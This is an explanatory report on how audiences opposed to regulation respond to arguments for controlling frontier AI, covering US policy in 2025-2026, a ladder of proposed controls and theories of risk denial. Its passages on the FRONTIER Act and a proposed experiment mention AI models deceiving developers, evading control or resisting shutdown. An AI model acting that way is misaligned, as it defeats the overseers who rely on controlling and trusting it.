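# How audiences opposed to government regulation respond to arguments for controlling advanced AI

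## Who opposes state control, and what controls on AI are proposed

The control of advanced artificial intelligence became contested in American politics after 2022, when ChatGPT made AI that writes and converses widely available. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable systems, known as frontier models. Some researchers, legislators and company executives fear that these models could cause harm on a very large scale, and most of their plans for preventing it give the state new powers over private companies. Many Americans distrust such powers on any subject. Their response matters because a federal law needs votes from legislators who have promised less regulation, and a treaty needs a president willing to sign it.

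### Four audiences

An anti-regulatory audience objects, on principle or out of distrust, to the state directing private activity. At least four groups do so. They may oppose the same bill for different reasons, so an amendment that satisfies one group can leave another just as opposed.

Libertarians think the state may use force only against people who injure or defraud others, and that a company does neither just by training a model. They would object even to a cheap and competent testing agency, because it would still coerce people who had harmed nobody. Most libertarians do accept courts that make wrongdoers pay for damage.

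Free-market conservatives worry mainly about the economic cost of regulation. They expect rules to raise prices, shield established firms from competitors and drive investment abroad, but they weigh those losses against the benefits, and they have no general objection to the police or the armed forces. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, shows how wariness of regulation can coexist with acceptance of the state's role in security. Its first section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and credits growth to the removal of "bureaucratic constraints", while its third directs federal agencies to design a programme for government testing of AI models.

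Anti-establishment populists object to the people who would run the controls. They see officials as remote or self-serving and think no better of the executives of large companies, so a plan for the two to work together looks to them like collusion. A populist can therefore welcome harsh treatment of AI companies and still oppose a new federal agency. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that when Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026, he attacked its "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes". He made this populist argument in court and did not ask for a new agency.

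Technology accelerationists object more to delay than to government itself. They expect faster progress to bring cures, wealth and military strength, so they see every month a regulator adds as a loss of those benefits. The AI industry pushed hard in 2025 for federal action to override state AI laws, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* recounts. A libertarian might dislike such an override because it is a large use of central power.

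The four groups differ over private auditing. Several bills would have independent firms, rather than civil servants, check AI developers. This partly addresses conservatives' complaint about bureaucracy, but it does little to satisfy libertarians if the audits are compulsory. Populists will ask who pays the auditor, and accelerationists mostly want to know how long the audit takes.

Surveys usually record a respondent's party but not these differences, and "Republican" is a poor stand-in for any of the four. The June order divided the administration. Transformer describes its signing as a victory for the chief of staff, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director over David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser who had tried to quash it. AM 920 The Answer's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reports that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an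 AI "Bill of Rights" and the Republican-led state House refused to advance it. Byron Donalds, the leading Republican candidate to succeed DeSantis, disagreed with Trump about overriding state laws. In Oklahoma, an accelerationist political spending group and a rival group that favours AI safety rules both planned to spend money supporting the same Republican congressman, Kevin Hern.

Opposition to a particular bill does not identify these audiences any better. In 2024, California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill much stricter than the state laws that followed.

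Averages by party can be badly misleading when a party is divided. Suppose half the Republicans in a sample are populists, 80 per cent of whom want to make AI companies liable for harm, and the other half are accelerationists, 20 per cent of whom want the same. The survey would show 50 per cent support among Republicans, which is 30 points away from the level of support in either group.

### What an AI catastrophe is

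An AI catastrophe is very large harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction. It could happen because people misuse a system, for instance to make a biological weapon, or because a system escapes human control and acts against its developers' wishes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists three routes to such an incident: the model helps someone develop or release a weapon, it commits an act such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or it evades the control of its developer or user. People who hear the word "catastrophe" may therefore picture either an industrial accident or human extinction,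 and a survey question that doesn't define the word will collect answers about both.

### The American setting in 2025 and 2026

Much of the federal effort on AI in 2025 went into stopping states from regulating it. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it, and later left a provision overriding such laws out of the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to withhold certain federal funds. The Center for AI Safety notes that the order cannot cancel the laws by itself. States still legislated, and Built In, a technology news site, cites a count of more than 100 AI laws in 38 states in the first half of 2025. Three state measures deal directly with catastrophic harm from frontier models: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, and Illinois's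 SB 315, which legislators approved in 2026.

Washington began paying more attention to the danger in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In May, Sacks and others stopped a first draft of an order on AI testing, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #170*. The order that Trump signed in June made testing voluntary. Ten days later the same government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, so though it disliked regulation, it evidently accepted some forms of state power. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according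 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Later that month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might fail even to introduce a joint bill before the November election.

The main congressional proposals of 2026 would impose new federal duties on AI developers and override state laws. Because these packages add some controls and remove others, it is hard to tell what legislators who support them think of regulation.

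### A ladder of controls

The controls that people have proposed can be put in order of the state power they need, from least to most:

1. liability in court
2. incident reporting
3. government testing
4. shutdown requirements
5. licensing
6. a pause
7. an international treaty

The order is approximate. A reporting rule with ruinous fines can weigh more heavily on a company than a lenient licence.

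Under liability, a company can build and release what it likes, and people it injures can sue afterwards. The state provides the courts and a standard of conduct. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Senate negotiators were discussing one such standard in September 2026, a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Liability is weakest for the greatest harms, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets and an extinction would leave nobody to sue.

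Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the government about trouble but give it no power to stop it. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says an earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, allowed 15 days, which the FRONTIER Act cut to 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would require reports of four kinds of event, only the second of which requires that anyone has suffered harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or their theft; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control; and a model's deception of its developer to get around safeguards, if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

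Government testing lets officials examine a model before its public release. Under the June order, developers may give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify through a classified process that measures skill at cyberattack and defence. OpenAI has proposed a stronger version, in which a federal centre would have to evaluate the most capable models but could not "approve or block deployments", as quoted by Transformer. Compulsory audits by private firms are a similar control. Legislators wrote them into both the RAISE Act and SB 53 but later removed them, according to CSIS, while Illinois kept them.

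Shutdown provisions either require developers to be able to switch a model off completely or let the government order a shutdown. SB 1047 contained the first kind, a "kill switch" that was among its most disputed provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary carried the burden of proof, and could then appeal to the federal courts. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The Senate draft included a related power to block the release of models that the government judged unsafe.

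Licensing requires a company to get government approval before it proceeds, whereas a shutdown rule lets it proceed until the government makes a case against it. OpenAI itself advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. In the spring of 2026 some administration officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Under a clause in the final order, nothing in its testing section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, nevertheless wrote that the order was "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". He was objecting to a stricter control than the order contains, and opponents of state control often judge a mild measure by what they expect to follow it.

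A pause would stop all developers, whether careful or careless. Transformer reports that in June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier models, which is weaker than calling for an immediate pause. Other proposals described as pauses apply to data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national halt to their construction, citing jobs and democracy, and New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on them. Supporting a construction halt because of electricity bills does not imply a view on whether to stop training models.

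An international treaty is the strongest proposed control because it would bind governments as well as firms, and because states would need some way to inspect one another. Libertarians can object to the coercion, and populists to the involvement of foreign officials. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024 are far weaker because twenty companies signed them voluntarily and they create no obligations between states.

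The AI controls in American law so far are among the lighter ones proposed. CSIS concludes that the most restrictive state bills failed, while modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. This is weak evidence about what anti-regulatory audiences will tolerate, since AI companies lobbied on these bills and most voters never heard of them.

### Belief, support and action

Believing in a danger, supporting a remedy for it and acting on that support are separate, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the others. The June order acknowledges that advanced AI creates new national security problems but rejects licensing, a strong remedy. Conversely, a parent may want AI companies held liable for harm to children without giving any thought to extinction. Support may not lead to action, either. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican negotiator, wrote in September 2026 that he was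 working with colleagues on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks from AI, but the talks stalled within weeks. Among ordinary citizens, action means voting, giving money or calling a representative, which researchers measure much less often than opinion.

Much of the gap between supporting a policy and acting on that support is due to salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others. A voter who favours mandatory AI testing but ranks it twentieth among public concerns will not change her vote over it.

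A message frames an issue by putting a particular harm, value, remedy or speaker first. Arguments for testing AI models can begin with Chinese hackers, a child's safety or human extinction and still propose the same policy. Governments also frame AI through the names they give their institutes. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute.

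Researchers use survey experiments to compare frames. They randomly assign respondents to groups, give each group a different text and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the texts. If 54 per cent of those who read about hackers support mandatory testing, against 48 per cent of those who read about extinction, the hacker frame is estimated to raise support by 6 percentage points relative to the extinction frame. Respondents usually answer minutes after reading, so the results show a first reaction, which may not last.

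Small samples make anti-regulatory audiences particularly hard to study. With 1,000 respondents split evenly between two texts, and opinion near 50 per cent, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points either way, so the effect in the example could just about be due to chance. Among 400 Republicans in that sample, the margin grows to about 10 points. If 100 of the respondents are libertarians, their margin is close to 20 points, and the survey could detect only a very large effect from a frame.

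## Why people may deny a danger when they dislike its remedy

People who dislike the usual remedy for a problem such as climate change also tend to doubt the danger, though a person can believe in a danger and still oppose the remedy. Researchers disagree about why. Some attribute the doubt to the values of a person's group, while others attribute it to dislike of the remedy itself, signals from political leaders, or resentment at being told what to do. A more charitable explanation is that many doubters reason sensibly and differ from believers mainly in their prior beliefs and whom they trust.

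### Group values

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that disputes about danger are fundamentally disputes about how people should live. Calling an activity dangerous blames the people who engage in it and invites restrictions on them. If they are right, people will tend to believe that activities they already disapprove of are dangerous, and to resist the idea that their own way of life is harmful. Douglas and Wildavsky classified ways of life by how far people rely on a group rather than fend for themselves, and by how far rank, sex or descent determines what each person may do.

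To test this, researchers had to measure such outlooks in surveys. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan describes two scales that he and his colleagues built. One runs from individualism to community. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money" at the individualist end and "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met" at the other. The second scale runs from hierarchy to equality, with statements such as "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country" and "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal". The full version has 17 statements about individualism and 13 about hierarchy, and a short version has six of each. Researchers reverse the scores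 for statements at one end and combine the answers to give each respondent a single position on each scale.

A person who scores as both hierarchical and individualist can be expected to play down the dangers of industry and technology. Accepting them would give her reason to restrict commerce, which she values, and to doubt the competence of the people in charge. An egalitarian who favours collective provision can be expected to believe in the same dangers readily, because she already sees commerce as a source of injustice. Hierarchical individualists do worry about other dangers. Kahan imagines a rancher who is unconcerned about the warming his cattle cause but worries that social deviance will bring disorder. Hierarchical individualists were also more inclined than egalitarians to think the HPV vaccine unsafe.

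Kahan's group calls this tendency cultural cognition and attributes it to the social risk of disagreeing with one's peers. An ordinary person's opinion about AI catastrophe has almost no effect on whether one happens, but it can affect how her friends and colleagues regard her. Without noticing, she leans towards their usual beliefs. She gives more credit to arguments for those beliefs, remembers the experts who agreed with them, and considers people who share her values better informed and more honest.

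People can deny a danger because they dislike its remedy even when they have no earlier opinion to defend. When Kahan and his colleagues studied attitudes to nanotechnology, about 80 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Participants who read nothing held similar views whatever their values, while those who read balanced information on its risks and benefits divided along cultural lines. AI is far better known than nanotechnology was, but many people have no settled view on whether a model could escape its developer's control, and a balanced explanation might divide them too.

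Critics have long complained about how these values are measured. Around 1990 Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, ran the first surveys with separate scales for hierarchy, individualism and equality. Later researchers found that answers to statements on the same scale often did not go together, and that one person could score high on both hierarchy and equality, in which case the theory makes no prediction. Kahan removes this contradiction by putting hierarchy and equality at opposite ends of a single scale. His scales are also more consistent. The short versions score 0.76 for individualism and 0.84 for hierarchy on Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers on a scale go together, with 1 being perfect.

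The scales may be consistent without measuring two separate things. In American surveys, the correlation between them has ranged from about 0.3 to 0.74, and at the top of that range the hierarchy and individualism scales both seem to measure largely conservatism. The hierarchy statements also draw on American arguments over race, sex and welfare, and Kahan himself suspects that a translated version would work poorly abroad.

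The scales also explain a modest share of what people believe. Once researchers account for age, sex and similar differences, the scales explain little more about how Americans judge most hazards, with climate change the main exception. If individualism had a correlation of 0.3 with disbelief in a danger, it would account for 9 per cent of the variation in belief (the square of 0.3). A correlation that weak can still matter politically, because people one standard deviation above the mean on individualism would, on average, be 0.6 standard deviations more doubtful than people one standard deviation below it.

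In reply, Kahan cites his group's finding that worldviews explained differences in belief about environmental dangers, guns and abortion better than education, income, personality or ideology did. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, also argue against attributing disagreement with experts to careless thinking. If part of the public were simply careless, it should disagree with scientists on every subject, but many people who reject the science of global warming accept expert opinion that nuclear power is safe.

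Respondents raise their score on the individualism scale by agreeing that regulation is a waste of time, so a finding that individualists oppose AI regulation is nearly true by definition. A study can test the theory only by checking whether individualists are also less likely to believe in the danger. The scale describes libertarians and free-market conservatives fairly well, but it has no statements about the company executives whom populists distrust or the delays that accelerationists resent.

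Kahan, Jamieson and colleagues acknowledged in *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* that existing theories of risk perception failed to explain why most hazards never divide people by their values. They proposed that a hazard becomes divisive when people circulate messages that tie it to hostility between cultural groups.

Attitudes to AI may not yet divide along political lines. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that left-right ideology did not strongly predict which kinds of AI regulation respondents preferred, though it is a poor measure of hostility to the state. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 5,255 American adults from a Pew survey into four groups by their answers about AI, and the groups more worried about AI also rated driving hazards as more severe. The paper presents this as support for cultural theory. But cultural theory predicts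 that people worry about some dangers more than others, and it seems at least as likely that some people worry more about everything.

### Dislike of the remedy

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem is real or serious because one dislikes the remedy proposed for it (Campbell and Kay, 2014, *Solution Aversion*). A listener who hears about the danger and the remedy together sees that if the danger is real, the remedy will be hard to refuse. The remedy conflicts with something she values, so she escapes the conflict by doubting the danger.

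Opponents of regulation might reason that if AI could kill thousands of people, the state should license it, that the state should not license it, and that AI therefore could not kill thousands of people. The conclusion follows from the premises, but a belief about what the state should do is not evidence of what an AI model can do. They could instead reject the first premise and look for a remedy other than licensing, which is easier if a speaker offers one.

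Most of Campbell and Kay's evidence concerned Republicans and environmental science, but they found the same kind of denial about crime among supporters of gun control. Campbell told Duke Today (2014) that people, whether "left, right or center", reject facts that threaten their ideology. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, also found that individualists and hierarchs were more willing to believe in global warming when the proposed remedy was nuclear power rather than pollution controls.

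Solution aversion can be a response to the remedy a listener expects rather than the one the speaker proposes. A listener who expects incident reporting to lead to licensing may doubt the danger as much as if the speaker had proposed licensing. Dean Ball, for example, expected the June order to lead to licensing.

### Signals from leaders

Few people have the time or expertise to judge whether an AI model could deceive its developer. They can instead adopt the position of a leader they trust, whose signal is called an elite cue. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that citizens who follow politics closely receive the most cues. Their opinions move in the same direction when the leaders of both parties agree, but partisans among them diverge when the leaders disagree.

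Denial would then start with a leader who opposes regulation and plays down the danger. His followers would adopt both positions, even if they had no feelings about the remedy before he spoke. Their denial should appear after leaders take sides, be strongest among attentive followers, and weaken if the leader changes his mind. In June 2026, the president's chief of staff and David Sacks were on opposite sides of the debate over AI testing, so the theory predicts no uniform Republican response at that time.

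### Resistance to pressure

Reactance is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom. According to the theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1966, when a message seems to take away a freedom a person believes she has, she becomes annoyed and wants it back. She may do the forbidden thing, attack the speaker, or deny the danger used to justify the restriction. The more she values the freedom and the more forceful the demand, the stronger her reaction should be. "The government must stop these companies now" should therefore provoke more denial than a description of test results that lets her draw her own conclusion, even if both speakers want the same law.

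Reactance seems a weaker explanation for AI than for guns or vaccines. Gun laws and vaccine mandates limit the choices of gun owners and parents themselves, while most controls on frontier AI would restrict a handful of companies. Reactance better explains the response of programmers who run AI models on their own computers and fear that licensing would stop them. Other listeners may simply resent being lectured.

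### Sensible distrust

All of these accounts suppose that something other than evidence shapes belief. But a listener can also stay doubtful by following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Under the rule, the strength of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some AI danger is real. A researcher then warns her about it. She thinks he would be 90 per cent likely to warn her if the danger were real and 30 per cent likely if it were not. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and he would warn her in 90 of them. He would also warn her in 270 of the 900 situations where the danger was not real. So 90 of his 360 warnings would be correct, and she should raise her estimate to 25 per cent.

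Now suppose she thinks that the researcher wants state control of AI companies anyway, and would warn with probability 0.8 even if there were no danger. He would give 720 false warnings rather than 270. Only 90 of his 810 warnings would be correct, so her estimate should rise to about 11 per cent. Her starting odds are 1 to 9. A trusted warning multiplies them by 3 (0.9 divided by 0.3), while a distrusted one multiplies them by only 1.125 (0.9 divided by 0.8).

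The figure of 0.8 implies a good deal of distrust. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models a doubtful listener as someone who mixes two descriptions of the source, weighted by her trust in it. One could be an honest researcher, who warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not. The other could be a campaigner, who warns with probability 0.9 in either case. If she gives the honest description a weight of one sixth, the probability of a warning when there is no danger is 0.8.

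A warning can sometimes lower a sensible listener's estimate of the danger. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models a listener who suspects that the speaker has an agenda. She assumes that he would use strong evidence if he had it, so a weak argument suggests that he has nothing better. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. She expects a campaigner to offer only a thought experiment 30 per cent of the time if the danger is real, because he would usually have a documented incident to cite, and 90 per cent of the time if it is not. When she hears only a thought experiment, her estimate should fall to just under 4 per cent.

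Disagreement can also grow because listeners start with different beliefs. If a warning triples each listener's odds that a danger is real, one who began at 50 per cent moves to 75 per cent, and one who began at 1 per cent moves to about 3 per cent. The gap between them grows from 49 points to 72, although they trust the speaker equally and have both moved towards his view. If a survey reported only the wider gap, this would look like polarisation caused by bias.

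Distrust can also spread from one subject to another. In the experiments in *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024), people who disagreed with a source on a moral question became less willing to accept its recommendation on an economic one. The effect largely disappeared when the moral and economic statements came from different sources. Agreeing with a source on the moral question made people little or no more willing to accept its economic recommendation. People who dislike a scientist's opinions on other matters may therefore be less willing to accept that scientist's advice on AI.

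### Telling denial from distrust

A second listener might also start at 10 per cent and consider the researcher honest, but hate the idea of licences so much that she gives his warning almost no weight. She too would end at 11 per cent, so a survey would record the same answer from both women.

Asking listeners how far they trust the researcher might not show whether their dislike of the remedy has biased them. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, points out that a person who wants to reach a conclusion may also distort related beliefs, such as how biased a newspaper is. A listener who dislikes the remedy could persuade herself that the researcher is a campaigner and then reason correctly from that belief. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) therefore separates a motive's effect on what people believe about a source from its effect on what they conclude once their view of the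 source is fixed.

People may believe in a danger more readily when the remedy changes even if they are not biased, because the remedy is evidence about the speaker. A panel that recommends nuclear power in response to global warming does not seem to want an excuse to regulate, so a sensible individualist has reason to trust it more. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI danger is real. She also thinks a known opponent of regulation would warn of it with probability 0.5 if it were real, since he would be reluctant, but only 0.05 if it were not. His warning should raise her estimate to about 53 per cent.

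Kahan, writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, accepts that many experiments on motivated reasoning (reasoning biased towards a conclusion a person wants) cannot show what their designers claim. People who keep their opinion after reading contrary evidence may have had strong reasons for it or heard the evidence before. He also distinguishes motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, in which people judge new evidence by what they already believe. In motivated reasoning, people's loyalty to a group determines both their existing belief and how much weight they give new evidence, so they can disagree even about a subject on which they had no earlier belief.

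To separate motivated reasoning from Bayesian reasoning, an experimenter needs a message from which a Bayesian would learn nothing. Thaler (2020) constructed one in *The Fake News Effect*. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans recruited online factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects including crime, climate change and gun laws. For each question, they gave a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their figure. This message came at random from a source that was always right or one that was always wrong, and they had to judge which. Since they already thought "higher" and "lower" equally likely, neither message was evidence of which source it came from.

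Thaler expresses the difference between the two ways of thinking in one equation:

log-odds that the source is truthful = starting log-odds + weight of the evidence + φ × motive

Here the motive is how much more the person wants the source to be truthful than false, and φ is how strongly such wishes affect her beliefs. In the experiment the evidence had zero weight, so a Bayesian, whose φ is also zero, would keep her initial belief whatever the message.

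People rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points likelier to be true than messages that did not (standard error 0.6 points), and the result held up in a second sample a year later. Motivated reasoning therefore exists, but the effect here is small. If ratings centred on 50 per cent, people were multiplying the odds by about 1.2 for welcome news and dividing them by 1.2 for unwelcome news. The same distortion would lower the listener's 25 per cent in the example above to about 22, whereas distrust lowered it to 11. This comparison is rough, since Thaler measured party loyalty rather than hostility to regulation, and the figures for distrust are invented.

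*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) used the same method to find out which questions provoke motivated reasoning, and concluded that a pleasant answer alone is not enough. If so, people would not deny the danger of an AI catastrophe through wishful thinking alone.

Thaler's method could test solution aversion about AI directly. Researchers would recruit people who object to state control in general. They would tell half of them that a high rate of AI models evading shutdown in tests would lead to federal licensing, and the other half that it would lead to stricter liability in court. Everyone would then guess the rate and judge whether to believe a message, from a source chosen by chance, that the true rate is higher or lower than their guess. No campaigner is involved, so distrust of campaigners could not influence the answers. If people doubted the "higher"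 message more when licensing would follow, dislike of the remedy would be the likely cause.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) varied whether people learned of real endorsements of ballot proposals before or after other information. Someone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule should reach the same final belief in either order. If the order matters, the endorsement may have changed how people processed the other information, though poor memory could also produce such an effect. In Merola's *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, over 2,000 Americans were told, mostly untruthfully, that they had done well or badly on earlier questions, or that their answers were like or unlike other people's. They then played a learning game about political facts awkward for one party or the other. The study kept politics out of the treatment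 so that any difference in learning would come from the wish for esteem or acceptance.

Researchers also disagree about whether clever people reason more politically. Kahan's group has reported that people who are good with numbers can be more divided, but *Bayesian or biased?* found that people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian answer. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) still treat the roles of prior beliefs and rationality as open questions. The Cultural Cognition Project has denied that cultural cognition is a bias, calling it "an integral component of human rationality". This narrows the dispute, because both the cultural cognition and Bayesian accounts hold that people look to those they trust for guidance.

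### What should change a listener's mind about AI

The explanations differ most usefully in what they predict when one part of a message changes and the rest stays the same.

| Explanation | Change that should move an anti-regulatory listener | Change that should do little |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural cognition | Value or messenger: the case appeals to her group's values, or comes from someone who shares them | More facts, presented in the same way |
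| Solution aversion | Remedy: liability in place of a licence | A friendlier speaker who wants the same licence |
| Elite cues | Messenger: a leader she follows takes the danger seriously | New wording from anyone else |
| Reactance | Remedy or tone: fewer commands and more choice | A new messenger who is just as forceful |
| Bayesian updating | Fact or messenger: evidence she can check, or a speaker with no motive to exaggerate | An appeal to her values that contains no new information |

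The best remedy to offer would vary by audience. A libertarian who accepts courts may believe in the danger more readily if the speaker proposes liability. An accelerationist may fear years of lawsuits as much as a licensing requirement, and would need a remedy that causes little delay.

Three of the explanations imply that a new messenger would help, so a new messenger's success would not show which explanation is right. A Republican leader who has always wanted AI rules should work as an elite cue, but his warning carries little information because everyone expected it. An AI executive leads no political group, so he should not work as an elite cue, but his warning should be credible if rules would cost his company money. Free-market conservatives who suspect that rules protect large firms may still think he is serving his company's interests. If the results in *Disagreement Spillovers*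 apply to AI, removing a messenger whom the audience dislikes will help more than adding one whom it likes.

Cultural cognition and Bayesian updating disagree most sharply about how people respond to facts. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied a national survey that was under way in Britain when a video about the Partygate scandal unexpectedly came out. Even supporters of the governing party lowered their opinion of the government's performance. Onishi argues that partisans are less likely to reason from loyalty when both the evidence of serious misconduct and the responsibility for it are clear. A recorded case of an AI model evading its developer's controls might have a similar effect on people who dislike regulation. But the incident would be small, and they would have to decide, probably with an expert's help, how much it reveals about a catastrophe that has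 not happened.

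## How guns, vaccines, climate and nuclear power divided the public

Americans have argued for decades over guns, vaccines, climate change and nuclear power, and those arguments provide a rough check on the theories of denial and distrust. Most of the surveys compare Republicans with Democrats. Two American surveys, one on guns and one on climate, also measured how people feel about collective control, so they come closest to describing people who oppose regulation.

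### Guns

The National Rifle Association, the main lobby for American gun owners, once accepted some gun laws, including the National Firearms Act of 1934, which taxed machine guns and required their registration, and parts of the Gun Control Act of 1968. Members who wanted no further controls took over the organisation in 1977, and in 1980 it endorsed a presidential candidate, Ronald Reagan, for the first time.

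Kahan and Braman (2003), in *More Statistics, Less Persuasion*, examined what kind of person opposes gun control. They analysed 12,378 responses from 1988 to 2000 to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Respondents said whether they favoured a law requiring a police permit to buy a gun. Kahan and Braman used other answers to build two scales, counting people as individualists if they wanted society to spend less on regulatory and welfare programmes, and as hierarchical if they took conservative positions on race, homosexuality, the armed forces and the death penalty. The individualism scale measures dislike of an active state fairly well, though it concerns spending more than coercion.

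With other characteristics held at their average, 44 per cent of moderate individualists opposed the permit law, compared with 9 per cent of people equally far towards the other end of the individualism scale. The hierarchy scale made less difference, with 21 per cent of moderately hierarchical people opposing the law, compared with 12 per cent of moderate egalitarians.

Kahan and Braman conclude that values predict views on gun control better than any other characteristic, including sex, but this is true only if the effects of their two value scales are added together. In standardised units, which make the effects comparable, individualism had an effect of 0.32 and hierarchy 0.18, compared with 0.38 for being a woman and 0.10 for party. On this question, at least, Republicans would have been a poor stand-in for people who dislike the state.

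Philip Cook, an economist who studies gun violence, accepted that values matter but doubted that they matter this much. In *Fact-free gun policy?*, he pointed out that values and background together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 6.4 per cent for background alone. Such figures tend to be low for yes-or-no questions, but other influences, including facts, could still matter a good deal.

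Cook's other objection bears more directly on AI. In national surveys from 1996 to 1998, 82 per cent of Americans wanted handguns registered and 77 per cent wanted background checks on private sales, but only about 37 per cent wanted a general ban on handguns. Most gun owners supported each of the moderate measures he lists. People whose values incline them to oppose gun control evidently distinguish between its moderate and strict forms, and may do the same with controls on AI. But wide support does not guarantee that a measure will pass. Congress has never required registration of ordinary handguns.

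A disaster doesn't necessarily change minds either. Kahan and Braman cite survey research that found little sign that the 1999 massacre at Columbine High School raised support for gun control in the short term, and no sign of an increase after about six months. People who agreed that the shootings were terrible could still disagree about whether more or fewer guns would have prevented them. After an AI disaster, one side might similarly blame the lack of rules while the other blamed rules that had held back defensive technology.

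### Vaccines

American states require children to have certain vaccines before they start school. These rules apply state power directly to families, yet for decades most of them caused no party dispute. *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) compares the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), two viruses that spread through sex and can cause cancer. States added the hepatitis B vaccine to their school lists with little opposition, and more than 90 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds had received it by the time of the HPV dispute. After federal officials recommended the HPV vaccine in 2006, legislators in dozens of states proposed to require it, and all but one of those states refused in the years that followed.

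Kahan and Landrum trace the difference to decisions by Merck, the maker of the HPV vaccine Gardasil. Merck asked the Food and Drug Administration for fast-track approval, which required a serious health risk, and the only one then known was cervical cancer in women. Gardasil therefore reached the public as a vaccine for girls of 11 and 12 against a sexually transmitted disease, and journalists wrote about promiscuity.

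Merck then funded a national campaign for school mandates. It enlisted Women in Government, a group known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. It also agreed to make large campaign contributions to Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who issued an order requiring the vaccine for school. Reporters uncovered the contributions, Texas legislators repealed the order before anyone was vaccinated under it, and Merck ended its campaign.

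The hepatitis B vaccine had become mandatory more quietly. Legislatures had delegated the decision to public health boards, which added the vaccine to their lists of those required for school, and parents mostly heard about it from paediatricians they had chosen themselves. Since this vaccine was also mandated, compulsion alone cannot explain the HPV dispute. However, religious conservative groups had promised not to oppose approval of the HPV vaccine as long as legislatures did not make it compulsory. Rhode Island added the HPV vaccine to its school list in 2015 through the ordinary administrative process.

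The comparison is suggestive, but the two vaccines differed in other ways. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so doctors could recommend the vaccine without discussing sex. Kahan and Landrum infer the effect of Merck's decisions from experiments and the order of events, and nobody can test what would have happened if the 2006 vaccine had been for both sexes. Their preferred route, in which boards settle the matter out of public view, also has a drawback for AI. It may avoid a party dispute, but populists already suspect officials and companies of making private deals, and would have good reason to object if they found out about this one.

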